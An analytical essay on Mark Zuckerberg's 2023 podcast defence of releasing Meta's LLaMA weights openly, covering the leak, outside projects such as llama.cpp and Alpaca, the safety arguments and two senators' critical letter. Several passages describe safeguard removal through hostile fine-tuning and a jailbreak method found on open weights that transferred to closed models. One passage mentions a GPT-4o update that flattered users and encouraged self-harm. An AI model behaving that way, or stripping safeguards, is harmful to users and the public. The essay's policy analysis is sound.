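# Mark Zuckerberg's 2023 defense of releasing Llama openly on the Lex Fridman Podcast

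## The first LLaMA, its leak and the interview

On June 8, 2023, the AI researcher and podcaster Lex Fridman released episode #383 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a conversation of more than two and a half hours with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They spent about forty minutes in all on AI and Meta's decision to share LLaMA with people outside the company. LLaMA is a family of large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Zuckerberg argued that sharing such models was right for the AI of 2023, but left open whether it would stay right for far more capable systems. Contrary to Meta's plan, anyone with a good internet connection could by then get the first LLaMA.

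### Weights and who holds them

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a computer processes text, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The "65B" in a model's name means that it has 65 billion weights.

Training a large language model is expensive. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper describing the models, reports that training the largest one took about 21 days on 2,048 data-center chips. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can run or change the model, whether or not its maker approves.

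The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private. Users send text to the maker's service and get text back, as with ChatGPT. When LLaMA leaked, The Decoder pointed out that this arrangement lets OpenAI control how its models are used and set filters against violent or sexual content. The maker can also monitor what people do with the model, update it, or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and the maker gives up those controls over every downloaded copy.

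Open source is an older and stricter term from software, meaning that anyone may use, study, change and share the program. Fortune (2025) notes that many people deny that the Llama models meet this definition. The first LLaMA did not meet it, because Meta limited the weights to approved researchers and prohibited commercial use. Zuckerberg uses the term loosely, mostly to mean releasing a model's weights. In the interview he called even the first LLaMA a "limited open source release".

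Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change how it behaves. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. They also use it to build in safeguards, the training and filters that are supposed to make a model refuse harmful requests. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them too, in any way they choose, and the filters on the maker's servers don't apply to their copy.

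### What Meta built, and on what terms

Meta announced LLaMA (short for Large Language Model Meta AI) on February 24, 2023, in four sizes. Touvron and colleagues had trained the models only on publicly available text, which made the work, in their words, "compatible with open-sourcing". CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 67 percent of the text, and C4, a cleaned-up dataset drawn from the same archive, supplied 15 percent. Code from GitHub, Wikipedia articles in 20 languages and books supplied 4.5 percent each. Scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange made up the rest.

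The standard recipe at the time picked the model size that gave the best results for a fixed amount of training compute. It would have trained a model of 10 billion weights on about 200 billion tokens. Touvron and colleagues cared more about the compute needed to run a model afterwards, so they trained small models for longer and found that one with 7 billion weights was still improving after a trillion tokens. A small model trained this way takes little compute to run, for Meta or anyone else, which turned out to matter a lot for what happened next.

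The table gives the figures Touvron and colleagues report, with OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) for comparison. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering the humanities, sciences and social sciences.

| Model | Weights | Training text (tokens) | Chip-hours of training | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 82,432 | 35.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 135,168 | 46.9 |
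| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 530,432 | 57.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1,022,362 | 63.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | – | – | 43.9 |

The main result, in the second row, was that LLaMA-13B scored higher than GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the weights. It also ran on a single graphics chip. GPT-3 stayed slightly ahead on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, by 81.0 to 80.1. The 65-billion-parameter model roughly matched the best models that Google and its sister lab DeepMind had described in print, though it was a few points behind them on MMLU.

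The researchers also tested the models for toxic language, stereotypes and truthfulness. They had the models continue about 100,000 text prompts and scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 1. LLaMA-65B averaged 0.128, but its average rose to 0.141 when the prompt asked for a polite, respectful and unbiased continuation. The smaller models became less toxic when given the same request. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that evaluations like these are "not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

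Meta released the base models without fine-tuning them to refuse anything. To prevent misuse, it relied on choosing who got the weights. According to Meta's February 24 announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the license was noncommercial and meant for research. Academics, people affiliated with government and civil society organizations, and industry laboratories could apply for access, which Meta would grant case by case. The stated purpose of these limits was to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

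Meta said it was sharing LLaMA because few researchers could afford to train such models, which was holding back work on bias, toxicity and false information. The same announcement opens with the words "publicly releasing", although researchers had to apply for access. In a Facebook post quoted in BigDATAwire's *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers* (2023), Zuckerberg likewise combined openness with a limited audience, writing that Meta was "committed to this open model of research" and would make LLaMA available to "the AI research community".

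### The leak

The arrangement lasted about a week. On Friday, March 3, someone uploaded a torrent of the model to 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent is a small file that lets BitTorrent users download pieces of a larger file from one another's computers, so a company can't remove the material by having it deleted from a central server. Within days of the release, somebody also proposed adding the download link to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, called this "a totally cyberpunk move" and concluded that "the genie is out of the bottle".

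Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, which carried the statement, said this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

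Meanwhile, Meta tried to remove the copies it could reach. On March 6 it asked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to take down LLaMA files, and Hugging Face complied. On March 20 Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against the project llama-dl, which held a script for downloading the weights. Because users had made so many copies of the project, GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. These requests did not affect the torrents, but they show that in March 2023 Meta was treating the spread of the weights as unauthorized. Zuckerberg's account in June was more relaxed.

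Chris Meserole, who ran an AI policy program at the Brookings Institution, thought Meta had tried for a sensible middle position and ended up "in the worst place of all". He told CyberScoop, in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, that the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. According to the same report, such a person could readily use LLaMA for spam and disinformation, but would need a fair amount of technical skill to fine-tune it for other harmful tasks.

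### What outsiders built

The skill needed to run LLaMA was falling by the week. On March 10, seven days after the torrent appeared, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, published llama.cpp, a C and C++ rewrite of the code that runs LLaMA. He wanted the model to work on a MacBook. To make it fit, he used quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, here in 4 bits. Four bits is half a byte, so 6.7 billion weights take up about 3.4 gigabytes before overhead. Willison, in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*, reported a file of 4 gigabytes. The quantized model loses some accuracy but fits on an ordinary computer.

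Gerganov wrote in his original notes, which Willison later quoted, that the program was "hacked in an evening" and that he had no idea whether it worked correctly. It did work, and Willison had the smallest LLaMA running on a laptop one night and the 13-billion-parameter model, which had beaten GPT-3, the next morning. Slashdot's *You Can Now Run a GPT-3 Level AI Model On Your Laptop* relayed an Ars Technica report that people soon had LLaMA running on Windows, on a Pixel 6 phone and, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card.

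Three days after llama.cpp appeared, a Stanford group released Alpaca (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions with suitable answers. The group judged that it behaved much like text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's commercial models, and estimated that reproducing it would cost less than 600 dollars. Their evaluation was preliminary and covered only single exchanges, so it is limited evidence that the two models were similar. They later switched off the public demo, partly because of hosting costs.

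Still, Alpaca showed that people without a big company's budget could greatly change a model's behavior once they had its weights. Meta had also intended its license for people like university researchers, so the leak doesn't explain everything that followed. The leak mattered more for llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA at home, because its users needed a copy of the model.

### The interview

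Three months later, Zuckerberg spoke with Fridman. The episode came out two days after two senators wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). Zuckerberg and Fridman discuss the Vision Pro headset, which Apple unveiled on June 5, so they must have recorded at least part of the conversation that week. Neither mentions the letter in the passages about Llama.

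In the video, *Mark Zuckerberg* on the Lex Fridman Podcast, those passages fall in three places. After a long exchange about jiu-jitsu, Fridman asks at about 0:18 for the story of LLaMA's release, and they stay with the model, the community around it and the plans for a safer next version until about 0:37. From 1:03 to 1:13 the subject is bots, scams and other abuse on social networks. From 2:10 to 2:21 Fridman asks about existential risk, naming Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and then about the power that building such a system would give to Zuckerberg personally. (The chapter times on the Lex Fridman Podcast's own page for *#383* follow the audio version and run about five minutes later.)

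Fridman raised the leak twice. The first time, he remarked that Meta had probably anticipated it, and Zuckerberg replied only that the company had shared the model with researchers. The second time, Zuckerberg said Meta had made clear that nobody had a license to use LLaMA in commercial products, and that reputable companies had generally respected this. But he said "it did leave the building", with so many researchers holding copies.

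That description is mild, and it applies a different standard from Meta's in February, when the company presented the restricted license as a way to prevent misuse. In June Zuckerberg judged the license by whether companies were selling products built on LLaMA. A license may well stop a reputable company but not a spammer who never applied for one. Zuckerberg said it had been "really neat to see" what outsiders had made of the model, and that thanks to llama.cpp Meta could now run its own versions on much less computing power.

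His main claims about openness and risk, gathered from the three passages, were these:

- Meta attracts better researchers because it lets them share their work.
- Many different groups should be able to build state-of-the-art AI, and the world would be badly served if a small number of organizations had superintelligence to themselves.
- What outsiders build on a shared model comes back to Meta as new ideas and lower costs, as happened earlier when it published its server designs.
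- Open source software is generally more secure because more people look for holes in it, and openness should help in the same way with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.
- Today's models are basic tools, a long way from superintelligence (by which people usually mean AI far more capable than humans across most fields; he gave no test for it), and LLaMA is about a tenth the size of the leading ones.
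- For the foreseeable future most of the danger lies in familiar harms such as fraud and scams. The AI in Meta's products should not make wrongdoing easier than the next best alternative, such as a search engine.
- Intelligence and autonomy, a system's capacity to pursue goals and make decisions on its own, are partly separable, and it is autonomy that most needs governing.
- Releasing models openly is "net positive" now. There is a good argument that it will remain so closer to superintelligence, but he had not decided.

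## Does openness make AI safer and spread power?

Zuckerberg argued mainly that outside scrutiny makes an AI system safer and that open release stops a few organizations from having the technology to themselves. He tended to treat these as one argument, but a person can accept either without the other, and they justify different kinds of release.

### The scrutiny argument

Zuckerberg made this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast while explaining LLaMA, and came back to it almost two hours later. He took it from open source software, where anyone can read the code, look for holes and try out changes, so that over time the programs "get hardened". He contrasted this with "security through obscurity", which means hoping that attackers won't find the holes because they can't see the code. Step by step, the argument runs:

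1. When a system is open, more people examine it.
2. Those people find flaws that its maker missed.
3. Somebody fixes the flaws, and the fixes reach the people who use the system.
4. So an open system ends up safer than a closed one.

The claim that openness improves safety is mostly right for ordinary software. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) urges caution about releasing powerful models, but accepts that publishing code often helps defenders more than attackers. The dispute is over how similar language models are to ordinary software.

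More people can get at an open model, as premise 1 requires, but they can't read it the way they read source code. Programmers write code for other people to follow, and a reviewer can trace a security hole to the lines that cause it. Training produced the 65 billion numbers in the largest LLaMA, and nobody can look through them and identify the ones behind a piece of dangerous advice. One reader commenting on LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), a free-software news site's post about a later Llama release, compared a model's weights to machine code and its training data to source code. On that comparison, people who download the weights get a finished program without the source.

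Researchers study models mostly by experiment, and many of those experiments require the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose open release let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier. Some behaviors appear only after someone modifies a model, so a company that offers the public only a chat window may unintentionally hide them.

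None of this requires giving everyone the weights, though. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggests restricted downloads for independently chosen auditors, staged releases, and rewards for reporting safety problems, but acknowledges that these can't match open release in every respect. Meta's original LLaMA license was roughly this kind of arrangement, at least formally. The scrutiny argument alone therefore supports the limited release Meta planned in February 2023 about as well as it supports a public one.

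Premise 2 holds up, although attackers are looking for flaws too. In 2023 researchers used the weights of two open models, one of them Llama 2, to find a way around their safeguards, and the same method also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Supporters of openness can reasonably count this as a success because it revealed a weakness that the makers of the closed models could then work on, but it also gave attackers a chance to exploit that weakness.

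The comparison with software fails at premise 3. A programmer who finds a bug can usually remove it completely by rewriting a few lines, and automatic updates carry the fix to users. With a model, developers often can't tell what causes a failure, and retraining may reduce the problem without eliminating it. The fix also has to reach users, and Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases on this point. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a better version, but existing copies would keep working as before.

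Software users also neglect updates, but an update normally protects them, so they have a reason to install it. A safety update to a model often removes a capability that some users would rather keep. And anyone with the weights who wants an unsafe model can make one by training out the safeguards.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* draws on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who weigh the effects of publication by asking whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how many people will help build defenses, how well fixes work and how easily they spread. Software fixes work well and spread easily, but AI models do badly on both counts. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will tend to favor attackers more as models become more capable. The balance varies from model to model, and better defenses could shift it.

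The argument that openness makes AI safer is stronger for the next model than for the one already released. Zuckerberg told Fridman that Meta was learning from how outsiders had fine-tuned LLaMA to make it safer, and would use their best ideas in its successor. He also liked a suggestion from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that a large community might one day fine-tune a model together, as volunteers write Wikipedia, though he hadn't worked out how. Meta can learn this way without recalling the released model, but the safety benefit arrives with a later model, while the flaws of the earlier one stay in circulation.

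### Building protection in earlier

Safeguards that developers add to an open model after its main training have a poor record of surviving release. According to Casper and colleagues, when outside teams test even the best of them, they last for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model would resist tampering longer if it had never learned the dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, all with 6.9 billion weights (about the size of the smallest LLaMA). One model was trained on all the text. For the others, the researchers filtered out biology documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. A simple program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a watch list, about 8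 percent of the documents in the main training set. The strictest filter dropped them all. A milder version used a small language model to recheck flagged documents in the last phase of training, and it let roughly half of them back in. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the original test, so they kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't reliably answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version that never showed the model the options side by side.

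On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best protections added after initial training. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

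This is the best evidence so far that an open model can have some protection built in, but there are large gaps. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well, which matters now that many AI systems can search the web. Another safeguard helped with that, but every model failed when the researchers combined both kinds of attack. They also note that 10,000 steps isn't very much, and the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-center chips. They think the harder part for an attacker may be finding good text to train on. Their biology collection came from a larger project, WMDP, whose datasets and tests together cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much of an obstacle finding such text is.

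The models were also small, had not been trained as chatbots, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. Filtering seems to work for knowledge, such as laboratory facts, but not for tendencies like toxic language, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

Developers have been slow to adopt such methods, or at least to report them. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025, none of them Meta's. The documentation for six models briefly mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss reported testing the effects of tampering with the model, and none mentioned training a model to resist tampering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes newer work on mathematically verifiable limits for models as promising but not yet shown to work at frontier scale.

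*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes built-in protections for open models as early-stage, but it also notes that users can still talk heavily protected closed models into breaking their rules. The maker of a closed model, unlike the maker of an open one, can respond when this happens.

### The power argument

Fridman asked Zuckerberg whether building a superintelligent system might make him the most powerful man in the world, and whether that would corrupt him. Zuckerberg answered by going back to open source. With what he had said earlier about the cost of training, his argument comes to this:

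1. Training a state-of-the-art model takes "hundreds of millions of dollars" of infrastructure, so only a few organizations can do it.
2. When only a few hold a very powerful technology, the world is out of balance, and that tends to cause trouble.
3. Releasing models openly puts the technology in many more hands.
4. So it is better to make such models widely available.

Premise 1 was well supported in 2023. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* put the computing cost of training a frontier model at $10 million to $100 million, excluding the purchase of a data center, and cited projections of $1 billion to $10 billion in the following years. Zuckerberg added that training was getting more efficient every day and would come within reach of more people. That is true of training a model to any given level of ability. By one estimate, a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million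 to train in 2020 and could have cost $450,000 by September 2022. But the best models kept getting more expensive, so newcomers could afford to build what the leaders had built a few years before.

Zuckerberg appealed to history for premise 2 but named no cases. The premise is plausible enough as a general worry, and few of his critics would deny it. They have more to say about premise 3, because "the technology" can mean a trained model or the ability to make one. Zuckerberg said he wanted many different groups to be able to "build state-of-the-art technology". Releasing weights lets those groups use and adapt a model, but it doesn't give them the chips, staff or money to train the next one.

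*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* estimates that the largest version of Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while answering a 750-word prompt costs at most a few cents. Meta was generous to give the model away to people who could never have paid to train it, but they would still have to wait for Meta, or a developer like it, to train and release another.

Meta also decided whether to release the model. People inside the company disagreed about releasing Llama 2, and by LeCun's account in Fortune (2024), Zuckerberg settled the matter himself, saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it." The license denied commercial use to developers with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited anyone from using the model's output to train other language models. Those terms hardly affect a student or a small business, but they limit the few companies big enough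 to challenge Meta and rule out one cheap way of building a rival model.

Still, downloading a model makes a user more independent of Meta than a subscription would. Meta may refuse to release the next version, but it can't raise the price of the old one, switch it off or read what people type into it. The permanence that makes flaws in a released model so hard to fix is an advantage here. The power argument therefore depends on public release in a way the scrutiny argument doesn't, because giving the weights to a few hundred approved researchers would do little to spread power.

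Safety advocates object that open release gives the same power to people who want to do harm. Attackers don't need Meta's resources, because Meta has already done the expensive training. Some need very little computing power even to run the model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* gives the example of an attacker who needs to find only one critical weakness to disrupt a piece of infrastructure. If defending is harder than attacking, equal access leaves everyone less safe. One LWN commenter compared open release of a sufficiently powerful AI to publishing toolkits for nuclear or biological weapons. Another replied that the science behind such weapons is already widely known and that the hard part is producing the materials.

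The usual reply to the objection is that keeping AI in a few hands is also dangerous. A company or government with sole control of a very powerful system could misuse it, and outsiders would have nothing comparable to help them resist or even check its claims. (Zuckerberg was still warning of an "extreme concentration of power" in his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*.) Attackers could still misuse an open model, so both choices carry a risk. Which is worse depends on how much damage one person could do with the model, and on whether wide access gives defenders enough to stop them. Casper and colleagues think the answer will differ between models, since some may be too easy to misuse if released and others may concentrate too much power if kept closed. The first LLaMA was well behind the frontier, so both risks were fairly small.

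### What Meta gets out of it

Zuckerberg told Fridman that Meta had its own reasons for sharing its models. Openness helps it recruit, he said, because many of the best AI researchers want to know they'll be able to publish, and Meta offers them that along with the computing power of a very large company. Outsiders' improvements, such as llama.cpp, also made the models cheaper for Meta to run.

Zuckerberg cited as a precedent the Open Compute Project, through which Meta, then still called Facebook, published the designs of its servers and data centers. He argued that if other companies used the same designs, they would improve them and make them cheaper. In 2024 he said this had worked, that suppliers had organized themselves around the designs, and that Meta had saved billions of dollars, as The Next Platform's *For Meta Platforms, An Open AI Policy Is The Best Policy* (2024) reports. The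 precedent is good evidence that sharing designs can save a company money, but it is little evidence about safety, because a server design doesn't help anybody commit fraud.

Zuckerberg had explained the business reasons more fully to investors on April 26, 2023, six weeks before the podcast came out. In Rev's transcript of that call (2023), he says that Meta, unlike some competitors, doesn't sell cloud computing and so doesn't need to keep its basic software to itself. He argues that Meta does better if the whole industry uses the same tools, because it can then easily adopt what others build. He cited PyTorch, Meta's free software for building AI models, which had become a standard in the field, and hoped for the same with language models. The Stack's *Meta AI investment* reports that he told analysts most of the companies training these models had business models that led them to keep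 their work closed.

Zuckerberg gave Fridman and investors slightly different reasons for the limits on Meta's openness. He told Fridman that Meta doesn't publish the core code of WhatsApp or Instagram because it isn't general enough to be useful to many other people. He told investors that some of the work had to stay closed to create "unique value for our products". Both explanations can be true, but the second fits better with what else he said about Meta's incentives.

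Meta's commercial interest in openness doesn't tell us whether Zuckerberg's arguments are right. Whether fixes reach the users of an open model, for example, doesn't depend on what Meta earns from releasing it. If a commercial motive were enough to refute a position, it would also refute the case for closed models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models and, as Fortune (2026) notes, generally keep the weights private. The benefit to Meta doesn't support Zuckerberg's case either, because a policy can save a company billions while other people bear the risks. Techdirt (2026) separates his argument from his trustworthiness in a headline that begins *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* and goes on to call him the last person anyone should trust to deliver it.

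Zuckerberg's business motive is more useful for predicting what Meta will do. On the investor call, he said Meta could be open because it had no cloud service to protect. If Meta later wanted to sell access to its best models, that reason would no longer apply, even if everything he said about scrutiny and power remained true.

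## Present misuse and the senators' letter

Two US senators also linked openness to Meta's business in a letter to Zuckerberg about LLaMA on June 6, 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In May they had heard testimony on AI from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two other witnesses, according to Hawley's office. The senators wrote that Meta might call the spread of the weights a leak, but its chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to its commercial success.

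### What the senators argued

The letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) is more favorable to open source than that remark suggests. Blumenthal and Hawley accepted much of what Zuckerberg would later tell Fridman. They wrote that open access lets a larger community see a model's weaknesses and find fixes, and that having the full model allows research that is harder on closed systems like GPT-4. They also worried that centralizing AI expertise would entrench the biggest technology companies.

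The senators disagreed with Zuckerberg about control. They wrote that "at least at this stage" of the technology, the maker of a centralized model can respond to abuse more effectively. Zuckerberg used nearly the same words to reach the opposite conclusion, telling Fridman that "at this stage" the world surely wanted more researchers working on LLaMA. Both sides limited their judgment to the technology as it stood in 2023.

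The senators' main charge was that Meta "should have known" the model would spread widely and must have foreseen the abuse. The claim about its spread is hard to dispute, because Meta handed out complete copies of a file that anyone can duplicate, and only one recipient had to pass it on. But the senators went too far in calling the release "unrestrained and permissive". Although its limits were weak, Meta did vet applicants and prohibit commercial use.

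The senators also wrote that Meta appeared not to have made any meaningful assessment of the risks before the release. They were relying on the paper and the model card (a short public description of a model and its limits), where they found measurements of bias but little about preventing abuse. OpenAI had published much more about GPT-4, even though it kept that model closed. Meta's researchers had also tested LLaMA for toxic language and false statements, but all these tests concern what the model writes and don't help anyone judge what will happen if strangers get the weights. Meta could have studied that question privately, so the senators asked about it first.

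### The evidence in the letter

In Blumenthal and Hawley's comparison, ChatGPT refuses to write a note from someone pretending to be the reader's son, who says he is in trouble and asks for money, but LLaMA writes it. The senators added that LLaMA would produce answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism.

This is good evidence that LLaMA lacked safeguards but weaker evidence that it was dangerous, because the note would be a few sentences long and any scammer could write it without help.

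The letter's only statistic is wrong, or at least garbled. The senators wrote that people had used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make pornographic deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people), and that these feature women "96% of the time". They cite a Fast Company article whose headline is about 15,000 deepfake videos, 96 percent of them porn. The senators thus took the share of deepfake videos that were pornographic and presented it as the share of pornographic deepfakes that showed women. The figure also covers videos, whereas the senators were writing about an image generator.

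The senators also left things out of their account of Alpaca, the chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA. They wrote that it was taken down shortly after release because of incorrect information and troubling responses. According to the Gizmodo headline in the senators' own footnote, the Stanford researchers withdrew it themselves, and rising costs were a second reason. The researchers could withdraw it because the public demo was a service they controlled. In that respect the episode supports the senators, who wanted Meta to keep the same sort of control over LLaMA.

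The senators mentioned that people had used LLaMA itself to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there. They cited a Vice article about people trying to get more matches this way, which is a little dishonest but much less serious than cybercrime. Their more serious examples, including malware, phishing and financial fraud, involved ChatGPT. It is reasonable to infer that criminals who misuse a guarded model would also misuse an unguarded one, but the same examples show that keeping weights private doesn't prevent misuse.

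Three months after the leak, the senators could point to very little harm done with LLaMA. There may have been more harm than they knew of, because nobody can monitor a model running on a stranger's laptop.

### Nine questions and no public answer

The senators gave Zuckerberg until June 15 to answer nine questions, several of them in parts:

1. What risk assessments did Meta make before the release, how many researchers did it approve, and how did it choose them?
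2. What had it done since then to limit the damage and track misuse, including fraud and spam aimed at its own users?
3. What did it do during and after training to prevent abuse?
4. Had it changed its policies on sharing models?
5. Had it considered giving researchers access through a service instead, and when did it think they needed the full model?
6. Did it have guidelines for when a model should not be public, based for example on its abilities or its size?
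7. How did it weigh risks before a release, and would it publish an account like OpenAI's for GPT-4?
8. Had it trained LLaMA on anything from users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp?
9. When did it use people's personal data for AI research?

The senators suggested an API, which lets outside programs use a model that stays on its maker's servers, or a restricted environment run by Meta. A researcher could have measured bias in LLaMA's answers with either, but building llama.cpp required the model itself. Zuckerberg valued outside work like llama.cpp.

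The sixth question exposed a gap in Zuckerberg's position. He told Fridman that Meta would have to think harder about openness as it approached superintelligence, but a model could become very useful for fraud or hacking long before then. He gave no threshold for that in the interview, and Meta adopted written ones only later. The senators suggested using size, but a small model can still be capable. Zuckerberg and others defended LLaMA as small, yet Meta's main achievement had been to get more ability out of fewer weights.

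Meta doesn't seem to have answered the letter in public. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, though he told employees that week that Meta was still committed to an open approach to AI research. A week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Meta was working on a new version of Llama that companies could use commercially. Meta released Llama 2 in July.

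### Three replies from outside Meta

Christopher Manning, who directed the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that he favored rules and norms for large models but did not consider LLaMA's release "an unacceptable risk". He acknowledged that people could use it for spam and disinformation. But the model was smaller and less capable than the biggest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and not dramatically bigger than GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model with 20 billion weights. He thought it was often better to regulate how people use a technology than whether they can get it.

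Manning also pointed to Falcon, a new open model with 40 billion weights from an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates. He thought it was better than LLaMA and concluded that withholding LLaMA would not have made much difference. His argument is strong for June, when the senators wrote, but less convincing for February, when LLaMA came out and Falcon was not yet available. Falcon does show that no letter to Meta could solve the senators' problem, since Congress can't tell a laboratory in Abu Dhabi what to publish.

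Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, objected to the examples. He said spammers wouldn't bother with LLaMA because they had much cheaper ways to write their messages. (He also had a stake in the matter, because he ran Together, a company that was building open models on a copy of LLaMA's training data.) He knew the economics of bulk spam better than the senators did, but their test prompt was for a different crime. Someone who pretends to be a son in trouble may have to answer a worried parent's questions, and a language model can help with that in a way a form letter can't.

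Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, was more concerned about how the senators were using their position. He called the letter a "nasty gram" with an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to pressure companies that host open models next, and so to regulate open source "without formally regulating open source". There is some support for his view in the letter, in which the senators mentioned that Congress was considering legislation and reminded Zuckerberg that Meta was already under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission. If the senators hoped to scare Meta away from open release, they failed, since it released Llama 2 within seven weeks.

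### Fraud first, superintelligence later

Zuckerberg took fraud more seriously than Prakash did. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he guessed that most of the challenge around AI "for the foreseeable future" would come from people using it for familiar harms. He thought fraud and scams were almost certain to get worse. He found the existential danger hard to prove or disprove, and doubted that current technology would reach superintelligence without further major advances. He worried that people would concentrate on the "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome, and do a worse job on the problems they could see coming.

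This is a sensible way for the head of a social media company to divide his time, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to release a model's weights. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote about fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy, the kinds of harm Zuckerberg himself ranked first. They didn't mention human extinction. If he was right about what matters most, their questions became more urgent.

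One of his two answers to the near-term danger was that AI would also get better at defense. Meta had built systems to recognize about 18 categories of harmful content, such as incitement to violence and the exploitation of children. He expected generative AI to test those systems, but was optimistic that Meta could keep up as long as it could give them more computing power and remained one of the leaders in AI. He said people who post hate speech mostly don't get more sophisticated, while governments running networks of fake accounts change their methods every time Meta catches them.

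Meta's record gives him some grounds for confidence about Facebook and Instagram, but its filters can't stop a scammer who uses email or the telephone. Zuckerberg said that when Meta makes an operation too expensive, the people behind it often move to other services. That protects Meta's users but may only move the harm elsewhere. His defense also requires the defender to have more computing power than the attacker, which is easier for Meta than for a small website. That requirement fits awkwardly with his hope of spreading AI beyond a few large companies.

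Zuckerberg also said that the next LLaMA would have the latest safety precautions built in. This partly answered the senators' third question but did nothing about existing copies of the first model. Blumenthal later acknowledged that Meta had documented more safety work for Llama 2.

### The next best alternative

Fridman asked how Meta would stop people from using its models to plan harm, for example by asking how to create fake accounts that Meta wouldn't detect. Zuckerberg replied that when Meta puts AI into its products, it tries to make sure nobody can get help with a crime. No system would ever be perfect, he said. The aim was that AI should not be an easier way of doing something bad "than the next best alternative". People still had Google, and "the information is out there". Spelled out, his reasoning goes like this:

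1. No safeguard will stop every harmful request.
2. Someone who wants to do harm will choose the easiest method available.
3. If Meta's assistant is no easier to use for this than a search engine, it gives that person no advantage.
4. So an assistant that meets this standard is acceptable, even though it sometimes fails.

This is a good standard for an assistant inside WhatsApp. Meta can assume that anyone misusing the assistant must put effort into getting around its safeguards. It can also watch for repeated attempts, close accounts and correct the model when someone finds a way past them.

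With open weights, one person can remove the safeguards and share the altered model, sparing everyone who downloads it that work. A fair test would therefore compare a search engine with the model after someone has removed its safeguards and retrained it, not with the model as Meta released it. Meta would also need to be more careful in deciding whether the model passes, because it couldn't correct a mistake after release.

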